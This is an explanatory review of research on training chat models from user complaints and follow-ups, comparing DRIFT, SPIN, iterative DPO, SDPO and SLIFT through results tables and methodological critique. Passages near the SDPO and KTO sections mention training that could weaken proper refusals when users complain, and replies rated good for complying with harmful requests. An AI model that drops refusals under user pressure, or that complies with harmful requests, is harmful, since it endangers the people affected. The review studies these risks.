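| OlympiadBench (maths) | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Average | 26.5 | 31.8 |

Jin and colleagues call this feedback lightweight and realistic. It contains little detail, but finding the first faulty step in a proof takes skill, and the simulated users could do it only because annotators had already found the errors. Real users who need help with a maths problem would often miss the error or complain about a correct step.

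It's also unclear how much the hints contributed. The largest gain was on GPQA, a science test, although all the training problems were mathematical. That looks more like a general change in how the model sets out its reasoning than like learning from particular mistakes. The rejected solutions came from PRM800K and the chosen ones from the rewriting step, so DPO could have reinforced any consistent difference between the two sources. Jin and colleagues didn't run the from-scratch control here, though it would have been easy to interpret. Each problem has a known answer, so they could have counted how often the hint led to a correct solution.

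## DRIFT and SDPO: training on complaints without a stronger rewriter

In the RLHI study, a small model wrote both replies in each pair, but most of the gain disappeared without a reward model to filter them. Two later methods need neither a stronger writer nor a reward model. DRIFT (Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, still trains on preference pairs. SDPO, which Kleine Buening and colleagues released in March 2026, doesn't use pairs and instead adjusts the probability of each token in the original reply.

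### How DRIFT builds its pairs

DRIFT takes its complaints from WildFeedback, where GPT-4 had already labelled the dissatisfied messages. Wang and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, as follows:

1. Warm start. They found 491 cases in which a user complained, the assistant revised its reply, and the user was then satisfied. The revision became the chosen reply and the first attempt the rejected one. The model trained on these pairs with DPO for three epochs.
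2. Take a ChatGPT reply that a user disliked and keep it as the rejected reply.
3. Have the current policy write the chosen reply. It sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve.
4. Train on the new pairs with DPO for one epoch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the updated model. The rejected replies stay the same, while the chosen ones change with the model.

The 491 warm-start pairs are unusual because a real user reacted to both replies. In step 3, nobody checks whether the new reply is better. If Qwen gave the woman with the stained rug another nine steps, that reply would still enter the loss as the chosen one.

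### The two baselines

Wang and colleagues compare DRIFT with two other methods that reuse a model's own replies. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN marks a reply from a set of good examples as chosen and the model's own reply from the previous round as rejected. It converges when the model's replies match the examples. In their experiments, SPIN raised a 7B model's average on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

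The other baseline is iterative DPO. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed an early version in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The model usually generates several replies, a scorer ranks them, and the model trains on the result before generating more. Wang and colleagues adapted both methods to complaints.

| Method | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | The policy's, written with the complaint in view | ChatGPT's, which the user disliked |
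| Iterative DPO | The policy's, written with the complaint in view | The policy's, written without the complaint |
| SPIN | ChatGPT's, which the user liked | The policy's, written without the complaint |

DRIFT and iterative DPO build their chosen replies in the same way, so any difference between their results should come from the rejected ones.

### Points and percentages

Each method ran for two rounds on about 4,000 examples, to match the number of satisfied replies available for SPIN. DRIFT and iterative DPO also ran on all 11,000 complaints. The table gives the WildBench task score and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, raw and length-controlled (LC).

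| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | Raw, 7B | Raw, 14B | LC, 7B | LC, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 55.08 | 37.69 | 36.65 | 39.73 | 43.58 |
| Warm start only | 49.11 | 54.93 | 42.67 | 40.25 | 42.06 | 45.78 |
| SPIN, 4,000, round 1 | 42.86 | 47.16 | 26.21 | 25.53 | 34.09 | 37.28 |
| SPIN, 4,000, round 2 | 37.86 | 44.04 | 20.56 | 18.57 | 29.00 | 30.91 |
| Iterative DPO, 4,000, round 1 | 47.07 | 51.79 | 41.55 | 37.14 | 41.35 | 43.14 |
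| Iterative DPO, 4,000, round 2 | 48.94 | 56.63 | 41.18 | 48.32 | 40.14 | 47.28 |
| DRIFT, 4,000, round 1 | 51.06 | 58.37 | 42.73 | 48.76 | 41.41 | 45.42 |
| DRIFT, 4,000, round 2 | 51.06 | 57.59 | 43.79 | 46.83 | 41.49 | 43.48 |
| Iterative DPO, 11,000, round 1 | 46.31 | 52.34 | 40.36 | 38.07 | 39.85 | 43.99 |
| Iterative DPO, 11,000, round 2 | 46.17 | 51.38 | 35.76 | 32.88 | 37.06 | 37.92 |
| DRIFT, 11,000, round 1 | 50.61 | 57.27 | 43.90 | 48.63 | 40.32 | 47.46 |
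| DRIFT, 11,000, round 2 | 51.69 | 58.30 | 46.64 | 45.33 | 42.72 | 44.93 |

On WildBench, DRIFT's best 7B model gained 3.03 points (48.66 to 51.69) and its best 14B model gained 3.29 (55.08 to 58.37). The abstract reports the 7B gain as "+6.23%", a relative increase, but the "+8.95%" it reports for AlpacaEval 2 is in percentage points (37.69 to 46.64). The relative increase on AlpacaEval 2 is about 24%.

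Wang and colleagues' table contains an exception to their claim that DRIFT beats both baselines on every metric. At 14B with 4,000 examples, the second round of iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.28, while DRIFT's two rounds reached 45.42 and 43.48. The warm start alone had reached 45.78.

Only two of the eight DRIFT models beat the warm start on this measure. The later rounds made replies longer, which raises the raw win rate. After one round on 4,000 examples, the 14B model's replies on WildBench were 23% longer than the untrained model's. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.11 points higher, but its length-controlled rate was only 1.84 points higher. After the second round, the replies were 45% longer and the length-controlled gain had disappeared. The warm start hardly changed the WildBench scores, so the gains there come from the later rounds, though longer replies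 may explain part of them too.

Wang and colleagues also trained the 7B model for five rounds. DRIFT peaked at 52.47 on WildBench in the fourth round and fell to 51.22 in the fifth, losing a third of its gain. They call this a stable plateau, but one run isn't enough to tell a plateau from the start of a decline. SPIN and iterative DPO both peaked in the first round, and even then they scored below the untrained model. On Gemma 3 12B, a stronger model that started at 60.77, DRIFT gained 0.96 points in the first round, but after the second it was only 0.11 points above the starting score.

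Jailbreak success and toxicity hardly changed. DRIFT also seemed to preserve variety. Across 50 prompts with 128 replies each, its replies covered more of the region of high-scoring answers than either baseline's.

### Why SPIN fell so far

SPIN is a poor fit for these data because it teaches the model to match its examples, which here are old ChatGPT replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.02 on WildBench, far below the untrained 7B model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves that when the chosen replies are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO is roughly the same as fine-tuning on the chosen replies. In one of the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar length-controlled win rates of 37.6 and 35.8.

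When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way on WildFeedback's logged replies, its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. So SPIN's results show the harm from imitating a weaker model, but not that satisfaction is a worse signal than dissatisfaction.

### What the theory assumes

Wang and colleagues have a different explanation. They argue that methods like SPIN stall because the chosen and rejected replies become too similar to teach the model anything, whereas DRIFT keeps a usable gradient. In DPO, each pair pushes the model with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Their lemma gives a lower limit for the average push:

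$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell \rVert\big] \ge \beta\,\tau\,p_0\,\Delta$$

The left side is the average size of the gradient from a single pair, whose loss is $\ell$. On the right, $\tau$ is a threshold of at most ½, and at least a share $p_0$ of pairs have $\sigma(-m)$ above it. These are the informative pairs, which the model doesn't yet separate widely. For them, the average distance between the gradients of the chosen and rejected replies' log-probabilities is at least $\Delta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.25$ and half the pairs still informative, the lower bound is $0.0125\,\Delta$, a quarter of the $0.05\,\Delta$ at the start of training, when every pair has a margin of zero.

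This means training keeps pushing the model as long as enough pairs are informative. But the lemma doesn't distinguish DRIFT from SPIN, because it applies to both. When SPIN converges, its chosen and rejected replies come from the same distribution, so at least half of its pairs have a margin of zero or less. Pushes from individual pairs can be large and still cancel out, and Wang and colleagues' result about SPIN concerns the size of the averaged push. If that push did vanish, the model would stop changing, which can't explain a fall of nearly 11 points.

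Under their improvement theorem, a small enough training step raises the true average quality of the model's replies. The theorem assumes that some share of pairs are informative and have a chosen reply that is truly better by a fixed amount. It also assumes that, on average, those pairs push the model towards higher quality, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

The proof leaves out all other pairs, which is safe only if they do no net harm. The omitted pairs include those built from misread complaints, about one in six pairs at the error rate Shi and colleagues measured. Chosen replies may also fail even when the complaint is read correctly, as those from WildFeedback's smaller models often did.

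### Is dissatisfaction the active ingredient?

Trained on all 11,000 complaints, DRIFT's 7B model scored 5.5 points higher than iterative DPO on WildBench, so the choice of rejected reply matters. But DRIFT's rejected replies differ from Qwen's own both because a user complained about them and because an older, often weaker model wrote them. A training run that rejected ChatGPT replies nobody had complained about would have separated the two effects.

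DRIFT doesn't include this control, but its experiment on UltraFeedback comes close. In that dataset, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers instead of users. DRIFT kept the lower-scoring answer as the rejected reply and had the policy write the chosen one. The table compares the largest gains, in points, over the untrained model.

| Measure | With complaints (WildFeedback) | Without complaints (UltraFeedback) |
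|---|---|---|
| WildBench, 7B | 3.03 | 2.25 |
| WildBench, 14B | 3.29 | 4.19 |
| AlpacaEval raw, 7B | 8.95 | 3.35 |
| AlpacaEval raw, 14B | 12.11 | 12.29 |
| AlpacaEval LC, 7B | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| AlpacaEval LC, 14B | 3.88 | 4.88 |

Training on complaints from WildFeedback gave better results than training on UltraFeedback on all three measures at 7B, but worse results on all three at 14B. The comparison slightly favours complaints, because each WildFeedback figure is the best of four trained models and each UltraFeedback figure is the best of two. The largest gains in the abstract, "+7.61%" on WildBench and "+12.29%" on AlpacaEval, come from UltraFeedback, so DRIFT can produce gains of this size without data from dissatisfied users, at least for the larger model.

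Geng and colleagues tested the same idea with even less information. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own replies to those of a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. No user or judge compared the replies. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The effect is small, but the two Llama models were probably closer in ability than Qwen2.5 14B and the oldest ChatGPT models.

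Pan and colleagues offer a way to understand this. They prove that when a policy fully minimises the DPO loss, each reply's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $r^{1/\beta}$, where $r$ is how common the reply is among the chosen replies relative to the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises $r$ to the tenth power. DRIFT's chosen replies come from the policy itself, a Qwen model, and its rejected replies come from ChatGPT, so training exaggerates whatever distinguishes Qwen's writing from ChatGPT's, whether or not users minded the difference. DRIFT trains for only one epoch per round, which stops well short of that optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

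The content of users' complaints also made little difference. When Wang and colleagues had the 7B model write the chosen replies from the original prompt alone, it scored 50.77 and 51.04 on WildBench in the two rounds, compared with 50.61 and 51.69 when it could see the complaints. Iterative DPO, however, improved by more than three points in each round when they hid the complaint. This gain fits the hindsight problem, because in ordinary iterative DPO the main consistent difference between the two replies is information that the model won't have when it answers a real user.

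If a company trained its newest model on that model's own logs, the rejected replies would come from nearly the same policy as the chosen ones, not from older ChatGPT models. This is much like iterative DPO, except that users would have complained about the rejected replies. It would be a much better test of whether dissatisfaction helps, and it is closer to what a chat company would do.

### SDPO: scoring a reply in hindsight

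SDPO stands for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization and isn't a variant of DPO. "Distillation" means training one model to match another's probabilities, and here both are the same model, with and without the user's follow-up. The process has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt $x$ with a reply $y$, and the user sends a follow-up $o$.
2. The model reads the prompt again, now with the follow-up attached and labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
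3. Instead of writing a new reply, the model computes how probable each token of the old reply has become.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that the follow-up made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

The training signal for token $y_i$, called its advantage, is the change in its log-probability:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the token given the prompt and the reply so far, and $q_i$ is its probability when the follow-up is also included in the context.

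In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects by repeating the instruction. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6, which drops to 0.06 when the objection is added to the model's context. The comma's advantage is $\log(0.06/0.6) \approx -2.3$, so training makes the comma less likely and the model more likely to stop after "YES". DPO would have rejected the entire reply, including the correct "YES".

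The size of the advantages also partly indicates whether the user was dissatisfied. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" had strongly negative advantages, but when the user instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, the advantages were close to zero. SDPO therefore learns little from someone who dislikes a reply and moves on, like the ThoughtTrace participant who privately objected to the padded workout plan. A change of topic sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, as if the user had approved.

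SDPO has its own version of the hindsight problem. Training on the rug owner's question about kitchen ingredients would make the model less likely to recommend a specialist cleaning fluid, even to users who own one. But Kleine Buening and colleagues score only the tokens in the original reply, so this wouldn't directly teach the model to recommend vinegar. The same limit probably makes omissions harder to correct, because missing content has no tokens to score.

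### Gains and one decline

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which supplied about 50,000 follow-ups. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than the models being trained, so the training was off-policy and its objective only approximates the one above.

The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a required format. Arena-Hard v2 is a newer version of Arena-Hard with two separate prompt sets, one of hard prompts, mostly in mathematics and coding, and one of creative writing prompts.

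| Model | AlpacaEval 2, LC | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard | Arena-Hard v2, creative | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

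Qwen3-4B had both the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the only notable decline, 1.2 points on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting follow-ups. They also chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which gave it an advantage over the other models. Most of the remaining gains are small, and without repeated runs, some could easily be due to chance.

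The fall to 18.9 after ordinary fine-tuning shows that SDPO doesn't work by imitating the logged replies. Some evidence also suggests that the follow-ups matter. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size but with less feedback, Qwen3-8B reached 50.7 on AlpacaEval instead of 51.9, and its score on hard prompts fell to 13.4 instead of rising to 15.5. But the two sets of conversations also differ in other ways. A better control would keep the WildFeedback conversations and replace every follow-up with the same generic request to improve the answer. If the gains stayed the same, they wouldn't depend on what users had written.

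### Does hindsight point the right way?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that SDPO increases the user's hidden reward. They assume that users choose their next message according to how rewarding it is, and that the model updates on that message like an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The average advantage of a whole reply then equals its reward minus $\log Z(x,y)$. Unlike the corresponding term in DPO, $\log Z(x,y)$ depends on the reply as well as the prompt, so it doesn't cancel. Under their assumptions, if a reply's reward is the same whatever the user writes next, its average advantage is zero, whether that reward is −5 or +5. The average advantage therefore measures how much a reply changes what the user writes next, rather than how much the user likes the reply.

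*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a model towards a better teacher with SDPO's loss can make the model worse, so training could fail even if the model with the follow-up does give better answers. Improvement depends on whether the particular changes in probability favour better replies, which a higher average score for the teacher doesn't guarantee. Results outside chat are also mixed. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found that learning from hindsight alone gave AI agents only modest improvements.

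### What SDPO saves and what it still needs

SDPO needs no dissatisfaction labels, rewritten replies, reward model or preference pairs. Apart from the training step, it adds only one pass through the model to score existing text, which takes much less compute than generating a new reply. A developer could therefore update a model while people use it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes such a system for personal agents, which learn from corrections and repeated requests.

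Kleine Buening and colleagues tested continual learning with simulated users. One user wanted short, casual answers suitable for a beginner. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won over 95%. When the preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the simulated user had instructions to judge each reply against the profile, so nearly every message contained feedback on style, which real users rarely give. The same model also played the user and judged the results.

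Learning from every follow-up is risky when the user wants something harmful. If a user complains about a proper refusal, as some do in WildChat, SDPO would tend to make the words of that refusal less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt.

SDPO's main requirement is that the user replies. It couldn't use about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because they ended after one answer. DRIFT also needs replies, since its dissatisfaction labels come from users' follow-up messages.

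## Does the content of a complaint help? Two studies that disagree

A complaint shows that the user disliked a reply, and often what was wrong with it. Knowing what was wrong added little in DRIFT, where hiding the complaint from the model that wrote the chosen replies barely changed the scores. Two studies tested the content of complaints more directly and reached opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues, presenting at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, found that replies rewritten to address a complaint were often no better than fresh replies, and sometimes much worse. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, answered that complaints help models fix their mistakes, but that LLM judges fail to detect the improvement.

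### Five kinds of feedback

Both studies use categories from an earlier paper by the second group, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The group took 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and removed those that were offensive or not in English. One author read the remaining 223 and found 101 pieces of feedback.

| Type | Example | Count |
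|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Fewer than a fifth of these messages contain an explicit correction, so a rewriter usually has to infer what the user wanted.

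The 2024 paper also trained models on such feedback. One was a version of Mistral 7B trained on about 8,400 replies that users had liked. GPT-4 preferred it to the original model in 78% of comparisons, but training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations gave 75%. The original model had not been trained to chat, so almost any conversations would have taught it how. Adding disliked replies to the liked ones raised the figure only to 79%.

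### Finding the complaints

To test automatic detection of feedback, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the same messages. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Even the second figure is poor. The detailed results imply that about 67% of all messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been right more often. Another table, which separates complaints from praise, implies that complaints made up only about a quarter of messages. That is hard to reconcile with the first count, but the detector looks little better there, since only 29.9% of the messages it called complaints were complaints.

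The main experiments used the same detector to select "complaints", so many of these may have been ordinary follow-ups.

Newer models also struggle, as GPT-5.1's low scores in Saito and colleagues' study showed. Some complaints are very short. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Complaints that became easier to detect when the detector could compare them with the user's previous message averaged 10 words, while those that stood out either way averaged 28.

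### Rewrites against fresh replies

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each prompt that had apparently drawn a complaint. For one reply, they gave it the prompt, the disliked reply and the complaint; for the other, they gave it only the prompt, much as in RLHI's from-scratch control. A reward model then scored the replies, once with the complaint added to the prompt and once without it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the first-listed reply.

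| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reply against the disliked one | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Complaint-based reply against the disliked one | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| Complaint-based reply against the fresh one | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |
| Chatbot's actual next reply against the disliked one | 58 | 25 | 74 | 29 |

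The hindsight problem explains much of the result when the complaint was hidden from the scorer. A scorer given only the first message has no basis for rewarding things that only the later message asked for.

It is more surprising that complaint-based replies didn't win when the complaint was visible. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's replies focused on the complaint and neglected the original request. Some messages may also not have been complaints, in which case there was nothing to fix.

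The scorer may also have been inaccurate. The 2024 paper used the same reward model, FsfairX, to compare replies from a very small model before and after training. A human annotator preferred the trained version in 69% of comparisons, but the reward model scored it higher in only 48%. Its rate was closer to the annotator's on a 7B model's replies (72% against 77%), so it may have scored GPT-4o-mini's replies more accurately than the very small model's.

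### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each of three sets of 20,000 replies from GPT-4o-mini. The first set contained fresh replies to random prompts, the second fresh replies to prompts that had drawn complaints, and the third complaint-based replies. GPT-4 scored the trained models on WildBench and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions scored out of 10.

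| Model and source of prompts | MT-Bench: random, fresh | Complained about, fresh | Complaint-based | WildBench: random, fresh | Complained about, fresh | Complaint-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

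On MT-Bench, using the complaint raised the score in three of the four settings and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, it lowered the score in all four, by as much as 20 points. Vicuna fell below its score before training, which was 26.0. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and the drops are too large to be due to chance.

Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints didn't help on WildBench either. Random prompts did at least as well every time. One reason may be that a complaint sometimes reflects a poor prompt. In LMSYS, the prompts behind complaints were less specific than average and more often lacked a real-world purpose, but this wasn't the case in WildChat.

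Liu and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks reward different behavior. WildBench's requests average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and tend to spell out what the user wants. A model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, though running the trained models on IFEval's checkable instructions would have been a simple way to do so.

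Detection errors are another possible explanation. If GPT-4o-mini often rewrote a reply to suit what was really a new request, the training data would have taught the models to answer a different question from the one asked. This would do the most harm when the question was long and detailed.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, because Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the disliked reply. DPO trains on the contrast between the two replies. This could make the complaint more useful by focusing training on what the rewriter changed, but it could also exaggerate any habit of guessing.

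Liu and colleagues tried one method that uses disliked replies, KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad and so needs no pairs. Training with KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data. The replies marked good included some that users had praised for complying with harmful requests.

### Planting errors on purpose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed their 2026 study so that they would know what was wrong with each answer. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, mostly about coding and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash make 2,000 faulty versions of them. It planted an error in each version by reversing cause and effect, leaving out an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic.

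For example, an answer explains how to clear out old accounts with a database command that deletes every user marked "inactive". The faulty version leaves out that condition, so the command deletes all users. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the short complaint a user might send, such as a reminder to restrict the command to inactive accounts.

A model then revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Both revisions start from the same draft, so a second attempt alone can't explain a difference between them. Neither ThoughtTrace nor RLHI had this control. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the revision had resolved each complaint.

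| Type of complaint | Model revising the reply | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, but the gain is over 30 points either way.)

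A smaller test separated the effect of a complaint's content from the effect of being told the answer was wrong. Without a complaint, Qwen fixed 49.2% of the planted errors. This rose to 59.5% when the message only said the answer was wrong, 65.9% when it identified the problem, and 80.8% when it also explained the fix. So about a third of the benefit came from learning that something was wrong, and the rest came from the content. Gemini's gain was much smaller but divided in roughly the same way.

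However, these complaints were better than most real ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant, specific, and clear about both the problem and what to do. Feedback met all these conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real users.

### What the judge preferred

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions directly, this time without seeing the complaint. On real conversations, it preferred the revision Gemini 3 Flash wrote without the complaint in 55.4% of cases and the one written with it in 32.5%. For Qwen's revisions, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%.

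This needn't be a mistake if both revisions solved the problem, since the one made without the complaint might be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the complaint-based revision had solved the problem and the other hadn't. On planted errors, the judge picked the successful revision in 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen. On real complaints, it did so in only 34% and 54% of cases, respectively.

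The same model had recognised these fixes when it could read the complaint. Without the complaint, the judge seems to have given too much weight to polish. In a further test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took revisions that still contained the planted error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again with and without the complaint, so both versions had the same number of revisions. In the 123 cases where only the complaint-based version fixed the error, the judge preferred it 34.2% of the time.

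But the judge can detect these errors. When it compared o3's original answer with the version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original more than 96% of the time for every type of error. It chose wrongly when the replies also differed in many other ways, so the paper's title overstates the problem.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues believe that models are worse at judging problems they can't solve themselves. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions in cases where only the complaint-based one was correct. Gemini chose the correct one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without the complaint, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) likewise argues that a model's ability at a task may limit its validity as a judge of that task. But the errors that Gemini needed the complaint to fix may have been subtler and harder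 for any judge.

The failure also depends on which model revises the reply. In a small trial with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the judge picked the corrected reply in 95.2% of cases where only that reply fixed the error.

### Personal and general complaints

Before testing the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected one person's wishes. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but a model that learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan would annoy most people. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and kept the 47.9% that passed. In a sample, a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of the model's classifications.

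This filter helps explain why the two studies disagree. Liu and colleagues did not use one, so their rewrites would have included the vegan recipes. A scorer given only a request for pasta rightly rates an ordinary recipe higher.

The filter also narrows what the second study can show. Its instructions treat "Make it shorter" and objections to tone as subjective, so it would discard many of the ThoughtTrace complaints about presentation and scope. Some of those complaints are personal, but many users would share others, such as the objection to the unrequested nutrition advice in the workout plan.

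Li and colleagues found a way to keep personal complaints without applying them to everyone. Their system, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into points and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something every good answer to the original request needs, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a wish for a cooking analogy. Everything else is "Null", including new and unrelated requests. When Qwen3-8B sorted real follow-ups, 19.4% of the points were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Null.

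SLIFT uses a version of SDPO to train one part of the model on the Fixes, so that they become default behaviour. A second part learns from the Specs when to suggest a refinement to a finished reply. The table shows the results for Ministral3-14B, trained on real conversations. The untrained scores are derived from the gains Li and colleagues report.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, LC |
|---|---|---|
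| None | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Fixes only | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes and Specs, both as default behaviour | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Full system | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model should neither discard optional refinements nor adopt them as defaults. The full system scores highest, but it is also the only version that can revise its reply. Making the Specs default behaviour worked about as well as discarding them, so these benchmarks show no sign that personal wishes did harm. They might miss such harm anyway, since a general benchmark doesn't measure whether a reply annoys a particular user.

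### Does the reply settle the matter?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the earlier negative result to faulty evaluation. Their evidence is strongest for planted errors, where the complaint is correct by design and people mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision fixed the problem (kappa 0.81).

For real complaints, the paper measured success against the complaint itself. A model that has read a complaint will comply with it more often than one that hasn't, even if the user was mistaken. Agreement between people and the automatic verdicts was also low, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement if nearly all the verdicts are the same, but the paper doesn't give the raw agreement rate. The same verdicts determined which reply the judge should have chosen, so the figures of 34% and 54% are uncertain too. If a verdict was wrong,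 a sensible choice by the judge would count as a failure.

The annotators couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new errors, and they found it too hard to compare two long technical replies. So nobody checked by hand whether the complaint-based replies were better overall. In some of the disputed cases, the judge may have had a good reason to prefer the other reply.

The two studies also use different controls. In Liu and colleagues' control, the model writes from scratch, so it never sees the error in the faulty draft and may not make it. The second study's control has the model revise the faulty draft without a complaint, which is difficult partly because the error is hidden. The second study therefore shows that complaints help a model repair a bad draft, but it does not show whether repairing the draft is better than starting again.

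A judge that can't see the complaint doesn't explain all of Liu and colleagues' results either. Their scorer could see it in half of the comparisons, and complaint-based replies still won only 48% on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Poor complaint detection may explain those figures better.

Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model. They gave their reviser the complaint, which a trained model won't have. They expect their findings to hold in training, but the SLIFT results suggest the effect may be small. Training on Fixes alone, which are close to what their filter keeps, added 1.4 points on IFEval and 0.5 on AlpacaEval.

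### What this means for benchmark scores

On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judge sees a prompt and two replies but no complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro often missed the correction under the same condition. If other judges share this weakness, these benchmarks will understate what a model learns from corrections and overstate improvements in polish. A small gain on Arena-Hard, like the one RLHI's follow-ups produced, is therefore weak evidence that complaints are useless. A large gain could come from polish, so it is also weak evidence that the model has learned what users were complaining about.

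A judge's bias toward polished prose isn't a good explanation for every bad result, though. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on complaint-based replies than before. GPT-4o-mini wrote those replies, probably in more polished prose than Vicuna's, so a judge with that bias would be expected to score Vicuna higher after training.

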